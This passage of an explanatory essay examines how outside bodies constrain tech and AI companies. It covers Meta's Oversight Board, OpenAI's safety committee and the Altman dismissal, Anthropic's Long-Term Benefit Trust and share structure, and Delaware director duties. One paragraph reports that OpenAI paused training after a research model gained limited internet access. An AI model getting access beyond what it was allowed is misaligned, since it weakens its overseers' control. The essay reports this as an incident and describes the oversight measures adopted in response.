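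Frimpong would give reviewers more power, including guaranteed time for testing and a formal way to delay a launch. Other researchers have proposed algorithm review boards of staff and outsiders, modelled on the institutional review boards that oversee medical research. According to Deng and colleagues, such boards are still rare in companies, and those that exist often lack clear authority or a place in the development process.

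Deng and colleagues want future regulation to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, because companies can set up committees and fill in forms without changing what they sell. They suggest requiring companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. The maker of the hiring tool would then have to explain why it launched with a nine-point gap between men and women, which would be better than launching without anyone having made the decision. However, by the definitions used here, this duty is still procedural, since the company could comply by writing a good explanation and launching on 1 June. A substantive rule would set the largest gap the tool may have.

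## Meta's Oversight Board and binding decisions

When reviewers can only object, a company may sell the product anyway. Meta's Oversight Board can do more than object, because Meta has committed to comply when the board rules that a post must be removed or restored. The board mostly judges posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads rather than AI products, but it has the longest public record of any ethics board with binding powers.

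### From appeal to ruling

A case usually begins with a user who thinks Meta wrongly removed a post or wrongly left one up. The user must first go through Meta's own appeals process. If that fails, the user can appeal to the board (Oversight Board, 2024). Meta can also refer cases itself, as it did in 2021 after suspending Donald Trump.

The board chooses which cases to hear and hears very few. Kate Klonick, a law professor who watched the board's creation from inside the company, puts the share at perhaps one in 100,000 (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026, *Scaling Laws* podcast).

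A five-member panel, with at least one member from the region concerned, then examines the post. The members ask whether Meta followed its own published rules, and whether those rules respect international human rights law. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the board, compares this to a court that applies a statute and then checks it against the constitution. A majority of the full board must approve the panel's decision, which the board publishes with its reasons.

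Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. The board usually adds recommendations about Meta's rules or how Meta enforces them. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but doesn't have to follow them.

In September 2026, the board told Meta to take two deepfakes off Facebook, one of a local councillor in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). Meta had originally decided to leave the councillor's video up, but the board found that it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). The board decided what happened to the two posts, but Meta still sets its own rules on deepfakes.

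### Who pays and who chooses

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has paid in. It started the trust with $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, board co-chair Carozza states that a further payment secures the board's work through 2028.

Meta is the board's only funder. If the board angers Meta in 2027, the company cannot stop the members' pay that year, but it can let the money run out at the end of 2028. The members know this, and it could make them more cautious as that date approaches, although there is no direct evidence that it has.

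One founding member writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Yoshino recalls so many rounds of interviews that he refused to do any more. Members serve fixed terms, and the trustees may remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings.

The Oversight Board had 20 members in July 2026, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The founding member thinks too many of them are lawyers and too few come from outside North America and Europe. Even so, the board is more independent than the advisory boards at Google, Axon and OpenAI.

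### What the totals leave out

Two board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 rulings and 300 recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every ruling on whether a post stays up.

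It is harder to say how many recommendations Meta has followed.

| Who counted | Recommendations made | Share that Meta took up |
|---|---|---|
| The board, in figures that two members cited in July 2026 | More than 300 | About 75% adopted, in whole or in part |
| The board, on its home page | More than 250 | 60% implemented or in progress |

Three-quarters of 300 is 225 recommendations, while 60% of 250 is 150. The home page may be out of date, and the two categories differ. Neither figure shows how much of a partly adopted recommendation Meta left out. The board has complained about partial adoption and about Meta "assessing the feasibility" of some recommendations for more than two years (Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*).

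The number of times the board has overturned Meta is also weak evidence that it constrains the company. The board chooses its cases, and many involve plain mistakes by Meta. Reversing those mistakes does not make the company give up anything it wanted.

### Which changes cost Meta something?

Most of the Oversight Board's rulings seem to correct mistakes that Meta has no commercial reason to defend. In one case, Meta left up a post showing a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a caption about self-hanging curtains, a disguised call for transgender people to kill themselves. Yoshino is proud of the ruling that Meta had to remove it, but he also says that anyone who had looked at the post properly would have seen that it broke Meta's rules. In another case, Meta wrongly took down a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. Klonick says that Meta is generally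 happy to correct such mistakes.

In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had left it up, and Yoshino concedes that its position was arguable, since the threats were a small part of a long speech. Meta removed the video even though the board's members feared that Hun Sen might block Facebook or shut down the country's internet.

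This is the clearest example of the board constraining Meta, because Meta had wanted to keep the video up and took a risk by deleting it, as it had promised to do if the board ruled against it. But Meta refused the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which it had not promised to follow. A suspension would probably have angered him more than the loss of one video.

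The board's recommendations have had wider effects than its rulings. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, credit it with several changes at Meta:

- a protocol for moderating posts during wars, riots and contested elections
- notices that tell users which rule they broke
- a way for people who commit a first minor violation to do an educational exercise instead of receiving a strike against their account
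- better detection of posts about breast cancer, which Meta's software had been removing because they showed nudity

These changes help users, and some of them took engineers' time, but it is less clear that Meta gave up anything by making them. A user who understands why her post was removed is less likely to leave, and Facebook benefits from having breast cancer charities on the site. Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, though probably later. Yoshino's other example is labelling manipulated media, which he says Meta was not doing until the board raised it in a case about a doctored video of Joe Biden.

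A stronger candidate is cross-check, a system that gives posts by some celebrities, politicians and other prominent users an extra review before Meta removes them. The board found that rule-breaking posts stayed up for days during this review, the period when they get most of their views. Prominent users attract audiences, so Meta has a commercial reason to be lenient with them. The board made 32 recommendations on cross-check, including that Meta take such posts down during the review.

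Cross-check also shows how much the board depends on Meta for information. Meta, then called Facebook, had told the board that the system affected only a small number of decisions. Documents leaked by a former employee in 2021 revealed that it covered millions of users, which the board's binding powers had not helped it to find out.

When Yoshino joined the board, he cared mainly about whether its rulings would bind Meta. He now believes its recommendations have mattered more. If he is right, the board does most of its good as an adviser, and its influence depends on persuasion and publicity, much like the influence of Axon's first board.

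Klonick adds that senior people at Meta who once tried to kill the board now like it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the policy staff. This is good evidence that the board is useful to Meta but, if anything, evidence against the board constraining the company.

### January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate those corrections. Meta also loosened its rules on hate speech, which allowed people to, for instance, call gay or transgender users mentally ill. These changes affected far more posts than all of the board's rulings combined.

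Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* reports that Meta did not consult the board beforehand. The board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking, but in April 2025, in rulings on individual posts, it criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not saying whether it had assessed the effect on human rights. It could recommend such an assessment, but it could not restore the old rules. The new rules also weakened the board's position in later cases, because it judges posts partly by Meta's own rules, although it can still appeal to human rights law.

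The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, an alliance of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others, urged the whole board to resign, writing that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight" (Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*), but the board continued to operate.

Later in 2025 Meta did ask for advice about Community Notes, but only on which factors should decide whether to leave a country out when it expanded the system abroad. In its March 2026 reply, *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, the Oversight Board warned of serious risks under repressive governments, in some elections and during conflicts. MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026) points out that the board did not assess the decision to end fact-checking in the United States.

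Meta also confirmed to the board that a user whose post receives a Community Note gets no strike, and that the post keeps its reach and any advertising income, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*.

Meta wrote in its response, *Community Notes PAO*, that it already tracked many of the factors the board had recommended. Such advice resembles the 42 recommendations that the hypothetical company in the earlier example had planned to follow anyway.

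In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in Latin America. It said it would consider launching the system fully and "transitioning" its fact-checking programme there once it was confident in the system (Engadget, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that the Oversight Board had warned in March that notes were not an adequate replacement for professional fact-checkers outside the United States.

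Meta made the main decision without the board and then asked for help with the details, so the policy would have stayed in place whichever countries the board had picked. Still, Meta has not exactly defied the board, which never told it to abandon the expansion, and a test is more cautious than an immediate launch.

Meta presented the 2025 changes as a way to allow more speech with fewer mistakes. In October 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs complained that Meta had wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to the American protest movement No Kings shortly before the midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva (Oversight Board, 2026). After Brazil's 2022 election, the board had asked Meta to publish figures showing whether its efforts to protect elections worked. Four years after the election, Meta had still not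 published them.

### Outside the board's remit

The board's remit has grown, though only with Meta's agreement. It now reviews some decisions to disable whole accounts. On 2 December 2026 it announced a case about an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and whose profile picture showed fascist and authoritarian leaders from Romania's past (Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

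The Oversight Board still has no binding say over how Meta ranks posts or sells advertising, or over whether it should earn its money by holding people's attention. Ranking can determine whether a false story reaches a thousand people or ten million. The board may comment on ranking, but its rulings bind Meta only on whether a particular post stays up.

Critics have objected to this gap since before the board decided its first case. In July 2020, a coalition of campaign groups urged the board's American members to resign unless they received the power to act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial across the platform (Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members*, 2020). The critics fear that distinguished experts carefully debating a few posts will make the whole company look accountable while nobody reviews its most important choices.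 Bednarz and Zalnieriute similarly suspect that Facebook created the board to gain legitimacy.

Yoshino had this worry himself. Before he joined, he kept asking whether the rulings would be binding, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now answers critics by asking what they are comparing the board with. He says its members have only a keyhole into Meta's operations, but that this is far more than anyone else outside the company has. He also says he has seen no evidence that the board has delayed any regulation.

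The last point is persuasive for Europe. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act, a demanding law on online platforms, in 2022, two years into the board's work. The United States has no comparable law, but Congress was struggling to regulate technology companies long before the board existed, so its inaction is weak evidence for or against the point.

Yoshino's comparison is a fair answer to critics who think the board does nothing. It is a weaker answer to those who called for a mass resignation in 2025, because they were comparing the board's continued work with a public protest at the moment when Meta had the most to explain. The resignations at Axon showed that such a protest can win a pause, but the protesters then lose their access. If the board's members had left, no one would have had the power to order the deepfakes removed in September 2026.

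### Would it work for AI companies?

In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos proposed that the leading AI companies set up similar bodies. They consider legislation necessary but too slow, and the companies' own arrangements inadequate, including Anthropic's trust, which they criticise for its secrecy. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Nossel, another member, drew on her experience at the board to assess what oversight of AI would require. On 1 October the board itself addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

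Yoshino and Lemos set several conditions:

- The company's funding must be irrevocable, and members must have fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause.
- The body must apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. These could be a charter the company has committed itself to or, as at Meta, human rights law.
- It must publish its decisions with reasons, make clear which of them are binding, and receive a public response to all of them.

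They also want members from around the world, since AI's effects cross borders.

The founding member who wrote in Just Security would go further and have a whole industry pay, so that no single company could threaten to withdraw the funding. Yoshino agrees that a board starting today should not depend on Meta alone. But when he sounded out people he knew at other technology companies, they turned him down. They saw the board as Meta's creation, did not want to give a competitor the credit, and could already read its published opinions for free. Klonick heard a simpler reason from people at other platforms, including TikTok, who said their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's. Meta announced the board in 2018, amid scandals over its handling of users' data and its role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Yoshino fears that AI companies will also wait for a crisis.

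The board's members have an interest in AI companies adopting its model, since they would be obvious people to consult or hire. Bell (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Its present funding covers only the next two years. The members are open about their seats on the board, and Yoshino and Lemos admit that it is "far from perfect". People outside the board, including Schuett and colleagues, have also found it a useful example.

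The bigger difficulty is that a decision to release a model is much harder to review than a decision to leave up a post. Five people can watch a video in a few minutes. To judge a model, they would need to know how it behaves across millions of possible requests, which takes specialised tests and access to the company's systems. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out what outside evaluators would need to work inside AI companies. It calls for several organisations in each company, each with deep technical expertise, to examine the models and how the company trains, deploys and safeguards them.

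The board also normally rules weeks or months after a post appears. If it decides that Meta wrongly deleted a post, Meta can put it back. But nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers still cannot undo an attack the model has already helped someone carry out. The founding member concedes that a body which only responds to cases after the harm is too slow for AI. Outside standards would also be harder to find, because human rights law covers in detail when a government may restrict speech but does not specify how much risk of a biological weapon is acceptable.

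Most importantly, the stakes for the company are much higher. Suppose that obeying a typical ruling costs Meta $1,000, and that breaking its promise would cost it $20 million in lost trust. Meta would then obey 200 rulings out of 200, but we could infer almost nothing from that record about how it would respond to a ruling that cost it $200 million. The case of Hun Sen's video is the closest to such a test, but Cambodia is a small market for Meta.

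The board's methods would fit some AI disputes better. For example, a user could appeal a chatbot's refusal to write a joke about a politician. The Oversight Board has already studied how AI models handle political speech. A company could easily correct a wrong refusal, and published rulings might gradually make its rules clearer. But Yoshino and Lemos justify their proposal with the risks of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons, and a board that reviews conversations one at a time would learn about those too late.

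## Power over directors and releases at OpenAI and Anthropic

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and a trust can replace a majority of Anthropic's directors. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company about a post, but it cannot stop a product release or dismiss anyone who runs the company. The only well-known use of such a power at OpenAI or Anthropic came in 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, who returned to the job four days later.

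### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so, and neither investors nor staff could vote to overrule them. Stokel-Walker reports that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

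People still dispute why the directors dismissed Altman. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*, a 2024 news story, links the dismissal to worries about safety at the company. An independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. OpenAI announced that conclusion along with the news that Altman would continue to lead the company, so it had some interest in what the review found.

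If the review is right, the episode is weak evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous product, because the directors weren't trying to stop one. It is better evidence about whether a board can dismiss a chief executive without having to reinstate him. Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the review's conclusion suggests, because directors learn about safety tests largely from the chief executive and the people who report to him. If they cannot rely on what he tells them, they can hardly oversee safety.

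The nonprofit board had looked very hard to overcome because it answered to no shareholders, which would mean a high *k* in the earlier model. In practice, overcoming it took four days of turmoil.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the foundation can still appoint and remove every director, even though the other shareholders could normally outvote a 26% holder.

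The stake gives the foundation a financial interest in OpenAI's success. If a new model would add $4 billion to the company's value, halting it would cost the foundation about $1 billion that it could have spent on charity. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to dismiss themselves to replace that whole board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both jobs "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

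OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, is also an observer on the company's board. He can hear what the company is planning, but he has no vote there and no director's duties to its shareholders.

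OpenAI created the committee before the restructuring, in 2024, by turning an existing safety committee into a board committee with the power to stop a release. heise online pointed out that all four members, including Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, were OpenAI directors, and asked how the committee could be independent. The members had reportedly reviewed the o1 model before OpenAI released it. At that time the committee's power came from OpenAI's own policy, which the company could have withdrawn. To remove that power now, OpenAI would have to break or renegotiate its commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

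The committee can halt a release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds, and it can require changes to safety procedures. Unlike OpenAI's well-being council, it doesn't need to persuade anyone. But Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough, and the release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. If every release needed the committee's approval, members could delay one by asking another question. As things stand, they have to hear of a danger, agree that it is serious and act before the launch date.

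There is no public record of the committee halting a release, though it may have changed some releases in private. As Aprill notes, it is hard to tell how well a company governs itself when it doesn't have to publish much.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. It first had to disclose who would control it, in a prospectus filed on 26 October. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares.

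| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
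| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Class F and Class T each consist of a single share, and neither entitles its holder to any of the company's money. If every public shareholder voted for a proposal and the founders voted against it, the proposal would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if the company had sold more shares to the public.

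*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on the founders' voting power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The founders lose their share of the vote entirely once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

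The founders have a financial interest in the share price. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion shortly before the listing. At that valuation, each founder would keep about $4 billion after the donations.

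The trust elects four of the seven directors. If those four agree, they can outvote the others and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. For much of 2026, the trust had no such majority. One of its four directors resigned in May, and loops found that the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. The six remaining directors were three chosen by the trust, two founders and one investors' representative. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. Yoshino and Lemos wrote in July that the trust's appointees held a majority, but those appointees held only three of the six occupied seats. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by appointing a fourth director.

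When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two of the trust's directors: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The committee that nominates directors is less independent. According to KSL, the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust is supposed to make the board more independent of management, but its control of the board has also allowed a manager to help choose directors.

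Accounts differ on how much power the trust has beyond appointing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* story, says the trust can block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it appoints.

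Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before taking a few actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops infers that this would give the trust time to have its directors stop a transfer. It is much less clear what would happen before an ordinary launch. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board over the release of a dangerous model.

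### The trustees

Because the trust acts mainly by choosing people, a lot depends on who its own members are. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees. The sitting trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic. In late October 2026 there were four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
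- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The trustees' independence depends on their having no financial interest in Anthropic, and a trustee who hopes to work there one day has such an interest. There is no sign, however, that Cuéllar treated the company leniently.

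The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, yet none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these may be good at spotting a chief executive who is hiding something. Unless they have their own staff or take outside advice, they are probably worse at judging whether a model was properly tested for its ability to help build a biological weapon.

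### Secrecy, short terms and overrides

In July 2026, before the prospectus came out, Yoshino and Lemos complained that the trust operates with almost no transparency, that its trustees serve terms of only one year, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override it.

The complaint about secrecy was mostly fair at the time but is less fair now. The prospectus sets out which directors the trust elects, what its share doesn't allow it to do and how its powers fit with the founders'. But according to loops, the trust has no duty to make public filings about the agreement that governs it. Outsiders can read the Oversight Board's reasons for taking down a video, but they have no comparable document explaining why the trust picked one director over another.

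Anthropic says its trustees serve one-year terms. The trustees elect one another, so a strict trustee mainly has to keep the goodwill of her colleagues. The short terms would be alarming if the company decided whom to reappoint, since it could drop anyone who caused trouble. The company's right to be consulted gives it some influence, though much less than Google had over its council.

The complaint about overrides needs the most revision. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend the original arrangement. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, shareholders could use the supermajority power described earlier. loops did not find this last power in the charter and inferred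 that it must be in the trust's private agreement.

All three routes change the rules of the trust but do not let shareholders reverse a particular appointment they dislike, though the complaint could easily be read that way.

The listing also changed who could override the trust. On general matters, public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. If so, influence has shifted from the outside investors who worried Yoshino and Lemos to the people the trust is supposed to oversee.

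This looks a lot like OpenAI in 2023, when the chief executive's supporters on the staff helped to defeat the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would not need to make that threat, because they would have votes. One defense of the arrangement is that trustees make mistakes too, and that people who chose to work at Anthropic may care more about its mission than a pension fund does. But the founders and employees also have the most to lose personally if the trust stops a profitable model.

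The trust should gain power over time, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once the founders' share disappears. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third up for election each year, which slows a hostile takeover. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share falling into the wrong hands. In that case, according to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

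### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Those rules come from the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI share, the public benefit corporation. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, illustrates the value of this form with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, asks us to suppose that Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. They would still have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on public debate as well.

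The duty allows directors to hold back but rarely forces them to. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A company that expects AI to cure diseases can describe almost any launch as a public benefit, because each new model might bring a cure nearer, but it can also describe a delay as a public benefit.

The people who bear the harm can't enforce the duty either, because under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only shareholders may sue over how directors balance competing interests. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Hugging Face could not have used this law to complain about how OpenAI tested its models unless it owned a large block of OpenAI's shares.

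Other public benefit corporations offer little guidance. The listed ones include the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021, eight years after it went public. All are far smaller than the AI companies, and none has had to decide whether to hold back a technology it thinks might kill people. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

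### Two pauses in 2026

Both companies held back at some cost in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause of only some training in August.

It is unclear whether the safety committee ordered the September pause, approved it or only heard about it. The committee's explicit powers cover safety procedures and releases, and a model in training is some way from release. Even a company that cared only about money might well have paused for 11 days, because after the break-in at Hugging Face, another incident could have brought OpenAI lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws.

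The changes OpenAI made with the pause may matter more than the days it lost. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. As with the hiring tool, objections at these earlier stages should meet less resistance than a halt just before launch. How much these controls constrain OpenAI depends on who runs them and who may order a halt.

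On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as intended. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

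This was more than Anthropic had committed to. In February it had dropped its promise to pause, and Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

The cost of a six-week delay is hard to estimate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks, but the company wouldn't lose all of that because it could keep selling its existing models. If the next model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion. That is a large sum, but Anthropic can afford it with $131 billion on hand.

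Amodei announced the delay, and it is unclear whether the directors or the trustees had asked for it. If the delay was his own idea, then nobody constrained the company in the sense used here. But Anthropic's structure may have made his choice easier. At an ordinary company, investors who disliked a delay so soon after the listing could try to vote out the directors. Anthropic's public shareholders can't, because the founders and the trust elect the whole board. The structure therefore protects a chief executive from shareholders whether he wants to go slower or faster, although the trust could still oppose going faster.

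The delay may also have achieved little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model the pace of AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably in part because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, and it measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. Even so, a company can make a real sacrifice without protecting the public much.

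### Powers that nobody has used

Most of the powers at OpenAI and Anthropic have never had a public test.

| Power | Who holds it | Who can remove or defeat it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive, as of 2023 | The nonprofit's directors | Formally no outsider; in practice, staff and investors | Once, reversed after four days |
| Appointing and removing OpenAI's directors | The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI would have to break or renegotiate its agreement with California | No contested removal known |
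| Halting an OpenAI release | The Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI would have to break or renegotiate its agreements with California and Delaware | No halt known |
| Electing and removing four Anthropic directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Appointments, but no removal known |
| Deciding general votes at Anthropic | The seven co-founders | Ends when fewer than three remain | Too new to have a record |

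An unused power can still change what a company does. Suppose a risky model would earn a company $60 million if released, but trying to release it and being stopped would cost $30 million in wasted marketing and bad publicity. If managers think the committee is 80% likely to halt the release, trying would lose $12 million on average (a 20% chance of gaining $60 million and an 80% chance of losing $30 million), so they will fix or drop the model before the committee votes. If they think a halt is only 50% likely, trying would gain $15 million on average, so they will try.

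In the first case, the committee prevents a dangerous release even though it has no recorded halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues' warning about untested powers therefore accurately describes what outsiders know, but the committee may have a real power that no one has yet proved.

An outsider can't learn much about whether a committee is strict from a few years without a halt. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a committee is equally likely to be strict or a rubber stamp. Suppose also that a strict committee has a 90% chance of getting through a year without halting anything, because managers anticipate its objections, and that a rubber stamp never halts anything. After three years without a halt, the outsider should still think there is about a 42% chance that the committee is strict.

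Deterrence works only if managers believe that the people with the power will use it and that their decision will stand. The events of 2023 damaged the second belief. OpenAI's directors and chief executive now know that most of the directors who last tried to dismiss a chief executive lost their seats. Halting a single model is a smaller step, and OpenAI's staff might accept it more readily than they accepted the loss of Altman. The commitments to the attorneys general also help, because employees can't overturn them by threatening to resign. The same would be true of the power to block dangerous models that several proposals in Congress would give the federal government.

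The best evidence of deterrence would be internal launch plans that managers dropped or rewrote because they expected an objection. Some of those plans would never have reached the committee or the trust, so even Kolter and Shah may not know how much their powers have prevented.

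## Laws that require procedures and laws that set limits

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware bind only OpenAI. Legislators could instead require every AI company to review its products for danger, and fine those that don't. This would fix the most obvious weakness of a voluntary board, which is that the company can abolish it when it becomes inconvenient. But if the law requires only a review, a company can still go ahead with the product whatever the review finds.

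### When courts check only the process

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railway car leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement or asking anyone to value the company. The court ruled this way even though shareholders were getting far more than the market price of their shares. The directors would probably not have been liable if they had studied the figures for a week and then sold at the same price. Delaware soon weakened even this duty by allowing companies to excuse directors from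 paying damages for carelessness.

The *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case about a healthcare company, requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and not to knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) survived an early challenge. It concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing food safety.

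The hypothetical hiring tool described earlier went on sale without the directors hearing that reviewers thought it marked women down. A *Caremark* claim might push a company to make sure such objections reach its directors. But the directors could still approve the launch after discussing the objection, provided they weren't knowingly breaking the law. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company and not to the rejected applicants.

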